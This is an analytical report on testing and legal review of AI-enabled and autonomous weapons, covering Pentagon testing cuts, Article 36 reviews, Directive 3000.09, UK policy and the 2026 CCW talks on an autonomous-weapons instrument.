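In 2025 GAO found that 79 major American procurement programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Language models, by contrast, are updated every few months, so a test that takes a year may describe a version no longer in use.

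But GAO does not put most of the blame on testing. Programmes often begin with unrealistic assumptions, and tests reveal the problems years later. Cancelling the tests would leave the problems in the weapon. GAO wants programmes to involve testers from the start, in addition to the repeated rounds of testing mentioned earlier.

Assaad and Dorsey agree that test methods need changes for AI but deny that these methods are entirely unfit for it. They argue that developers have often sidelined testing to move faster. Commercial firms can release a product and correct it with updates, but in war a mistake may kill someone before the update arrives. Kwik's proposal also relies on corrections after release, but in addition to full testing.

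The old testing process is too slow for software that changes monthly, and the Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to run a faster one. A model with a new version every month needs 12 rounds of testing a year, which takes more testers or much more automation. Yet between May 2025 and January 2026, authorised civilian posts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, fell from 19 to five for land warfare and from 14 to six for air warfare, according to GAO. GAO also reports that staff had trouble getting test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The office's budget fell by almost 80 percent, according to a letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

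Hegseth justified the cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office by saying that it had redundant and non-essential functions and that removing them would save $300 million a year (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (Defense One, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). The army, navy and air force still run their own tests.

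That defence depends on the services' willingness to report bad results about weapons they want. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services might use a fast acquisition route to avoid some tests, but this is not a documented case.

The Pentagon's division of responsible AI specialists is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports, and the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not carried it out by late October.

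Congress also told DOT&E to report within 60 days of the 2026 budget law on how the reorganisation had affected its testing. DOT&E had not reported by May, according to Military Times, so the public evidence of the effects still comes largely from what its remaining staff told GAO.

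## Which rules require such assessments?

No treaty requires a state to consider an AI weapon's operating environment, deployment timing and interaction with other AI systems when assessing it. The binding rules are older and more general, and require most states to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. Some governments have added their own instructions, which they can change or waive.

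### What a legal review has to cover

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined, though the US armed forces review new weapons under their own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges every state to conduct such reviews. On 4 September 2026, Türkiye told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It added, according to the United Nations transcript, that accepting a text on the subject did not mean accepting it as customary law.

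The article is one sentence long. It covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but doesn't specify who should do the review or what tests they need, and doesn't require the state to publish the result. Outsiders would therefore have trouble telling whether a ministry had assembled lawyers and engineers and ordered a year of trials, or had only asked one lawyer to read the manufacturer's promotional material.

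The word "circumstances" in the article brings the operating environment into a review, and a reviewer who can rule out use over towns can also limit flight time. The article does not direct anyone to consider other AI systems. Escalation is even easier to miss, because reviewers assess whether a state could use the weapon lawfully. A border patrol that returned fire accurately, and only at soldiers, might comply with every rule on targets and still turn a standoff into a war.

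It is also unclear whether the article covers decision-support systems. The gun crew shells the coordinates that the brigade's artillery software proposes, so a lawyer could reasonably call the software part of a method of warfare, even though it doesn't fire anything itself. A state that disagreed could skip the review.

The Pentagon has recently tried to speed up its reviews of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Hegseth signed a counter-drone memorandum on 28 September 2026 and later reissued it, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. That gives them time to read a test report, but usually not to commission a test. However, the ten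 days start only when the information arrives, so a lawyer could still insist on more evidence.

Under the same memorandum, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This sensibly avoids duplicate work. It is riskier to require, as the memorandum also does, that officials use one part of the government's clearance of a weapon to speed up approval for other commanders "facing the same threat". Two bases can face the same drones in very different surroundings. A gun that is safe at a desert base could send stray rounds into homes beside another base. Officials who refuse a request must also sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, which gives busy officials a reason to approve if approval takes less paperwork.

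### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's definitions depend on what the operator does, not on how advanced the technology is. The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the UN does. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

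The 2023 version addresses the operating environment and mission length more directly than Article 36 does. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other environmental limits that match the commander's intentions. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding.

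Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship from sudden or massed attacks don't need this senior approval. The exemption is understandable, because militaries have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles. But it would probably also cover a system like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

The directive binds department officials but is not a law. The deputy secretary can waive its requirement for senior approval when there is an urgent military need, which is most likely in a crisis. The department's new waiver board could probably waive most of its other requirements, because they are not in statute. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 4697, would put definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons into statute. Definitions alone would not require any tests, but the board could not waive a testing requirement written into the same law.

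Software such as Maven is largely outside the directive because it proposes targets to people and is not itself a weapon. Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the directive. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he thinks generals who trust their dashboards too much are a greater danger than killer drones. If he is right, leaving out such software is a serious omission.

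The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Annual reviews suit AI much better than the ten-year gap between the first two versions. But no new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report summarised by RTVI. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

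The memorandum requires the armed forces to ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Assessing robustness by that definition would require testing for distribution shift. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for AI. It doesn't mention escalation or interactions between AI systems, and nobody outside the government can enforce it in court.

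Another provision affects the decision to withdraw a weapon. No company may have the ability to disable or materially modify an AI system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a system during a battle. It also means a developer who discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the government to act.

### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

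Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reports that James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, repeated the phrase in Parliament in 2023 and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

In February 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems, which it considered out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, later suggested that exceptional circumstances might require taking people out of the decision. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official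 told the Financial Times that the country's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

That remark is a reason to expect faster enemy weapons, but it doesn't show that British weapons would hit the right targets without a person. The change might also need less rewriting than the headlines imply. The published phrase requires human involvement in weapons that select targets, but it doesn't require a human to select each target. An officer who set the munition's area and flight time would be involved, and the ministry could decide that this was appropriate.

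In December 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that autonomous weapons could reduce risks to British personnel and help forces operate where an enemy tries to keep them out, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. He also said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force.

The phrase at least allows for the same weapon to need different supervision in different places. Launching the munition at a warship on the open sea might need only one officer's decision, while over the town someone should probably watch the video throughout. But it doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate or what evidence they need. The ministry's internal instructions on AI, issued in 2024 as JSP 936, are more detailed, but they too are policy and not law.

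War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and since August it has had access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its models. Training on these data should help in a similar war, but the models could still fail over different terrain or against different vehicles.

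### The UN text

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty.

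The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contains limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and also calls on states to test weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use in operational environments. Under the draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention. They should also take measures against automation bias and have a way to investigate incidents. The draft doesn't mention escalation or interaction between AI systems.

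The text changed several times over the next nine months. By July the limit to military objects was gone, as the ICRC noted, but other parts had become stronger. The July draft called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments, which could reveal distribution shift. It also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

On the last day of the talks, diplomats doubted that states would agree on anything, as Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late without missing its deadline. The meeting's report is therefore dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

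Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what negotiators removed:

- the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the references to design and development
- the reference to ethical considerations
- international law other than humanitarian law

According to the Washington Post's sources, American and Russian diplomats also removed a provision that a person must check targets chosen by AI before a strike. They made their changes in private over about 15 hours. Each of the two countries had brought roughly ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up. The American position is hard to reconcile with the June memorandum, which orders the Pentagon to use only AI that is reliable. A government can want a standard for its own forces without accepting it as an international rule, but other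 states then have no agreed way to check whether it complies.

The adopted text still contains a definition, a requirement for human control and judgement, and measures for reducing risk during a weapon's life. The limits on duration and area are not among the reported cuts, so they probably survived in some form. Nothing suggests that the limit to military objects was restored. According to the United Nations transcript of the later preparatory meeting, the chair did not include escalation or interaction between AI systems when describing the final elements.

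Narrowing the text to humanitarian law makes it harder to add escalation. Humanitarian law governs how parties fight, while the UN Charter governs when states may use force. If two patrol boats fire only at each other and start a war, the main legal question may be whether either state was allowed to use force, which the text no longer covers.

The definition may be the most useful part of the text. Before the group adopted the text, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of" rather than on its main purpose. A loitering munition that can choose its own targets should therefore meet the definition even if its crew usually chooses for it. By the chair's reading, a crew selects a specific group of targets when it picks out a particular enemy formation, but not when it tells the munition to look for tanks, because the software then decides which tanks to attack.

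The elements as a whole are not binding. In the December draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews, but by the last day the paragraph on reviews used "must". Türkiye put on record that it took "must" to refer only to obligations each state already had.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations. A clear majority supported the idea of a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

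| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
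| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference finally agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The experts will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and whether states need to develop it further. They will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

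Løvold calls this a failure that gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rule in the CCW. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Both descriptions are accurate, because states have promised for the first time to produce a document, but Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming law.

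### Why states disagree

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient. According to the June memorandum, AI can enable precise strikes with less harm to civilians and should keep American forces ahead of their rivals. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN that the country rejected any global scheme for controlling AI.

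Existing law applies, but it mostly requires results, such as directing attacks only at military objectives, and leaves states to decide how much evidence they need. So a state that has flown a weapon 3,000 times without error and one that has flown it ten times can both claim to comply.

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It objects to a text that would "merely restate" humanitarian law, and partly agrees with Russia, since such a text would add little. It therefore proposes specific limits that an outsider could check, such as a ban on weapons whose target profile represents a person.

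At the preparatory meeting, Austria, one of the states seeking a treaty, argued for acting quickly because armed forces are adopting the technology fast and, without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. It also argued that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle. China welcomed the report and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone. Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus in November.

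Enough states support negotiations to win a vote. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (55 percent). In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a call to negotiate an instrument. The vote committed them to very little, but it suggests that a treaty could gain members outside the CCW.

Governments have negotiated treaties outside the CCW before, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and might come sooner, because no opponent could veto it. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one too. Russia has already told the CCW that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive.

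Voluntary agreements have also lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed the blueprint's successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### The rules and the three factors

In the table, "absent" means that a rule does not specifically address a factor. Assessors may still consider it if they choose to.

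| Rule | Operating environment | Deployment timing | Interaction with other AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Binding | Binding as conditions change during an attack; absent for the risk of starting a war | Absent |
| Article 36 legal review | Binding on parties to the Protocol, through "circumstances" | Binding before use; unclear for updates | Absent |
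| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binding within the Pentagon, with waivers | Binding within the Pentagon for the length of an engagement; absent for crises | Partial: adaptive enemies, but not AI systems as such |
| UK policy of 2022 | Government policy, through "context-appropriate" | Government policy, through the same phrase | Absent |
| UN elements, September 2026 | Voluntary: effects "in different circumstances" | Voluntary: limits on duration, if they survived | Absent, by the chair's account |
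| UN instrument planned for 2028 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
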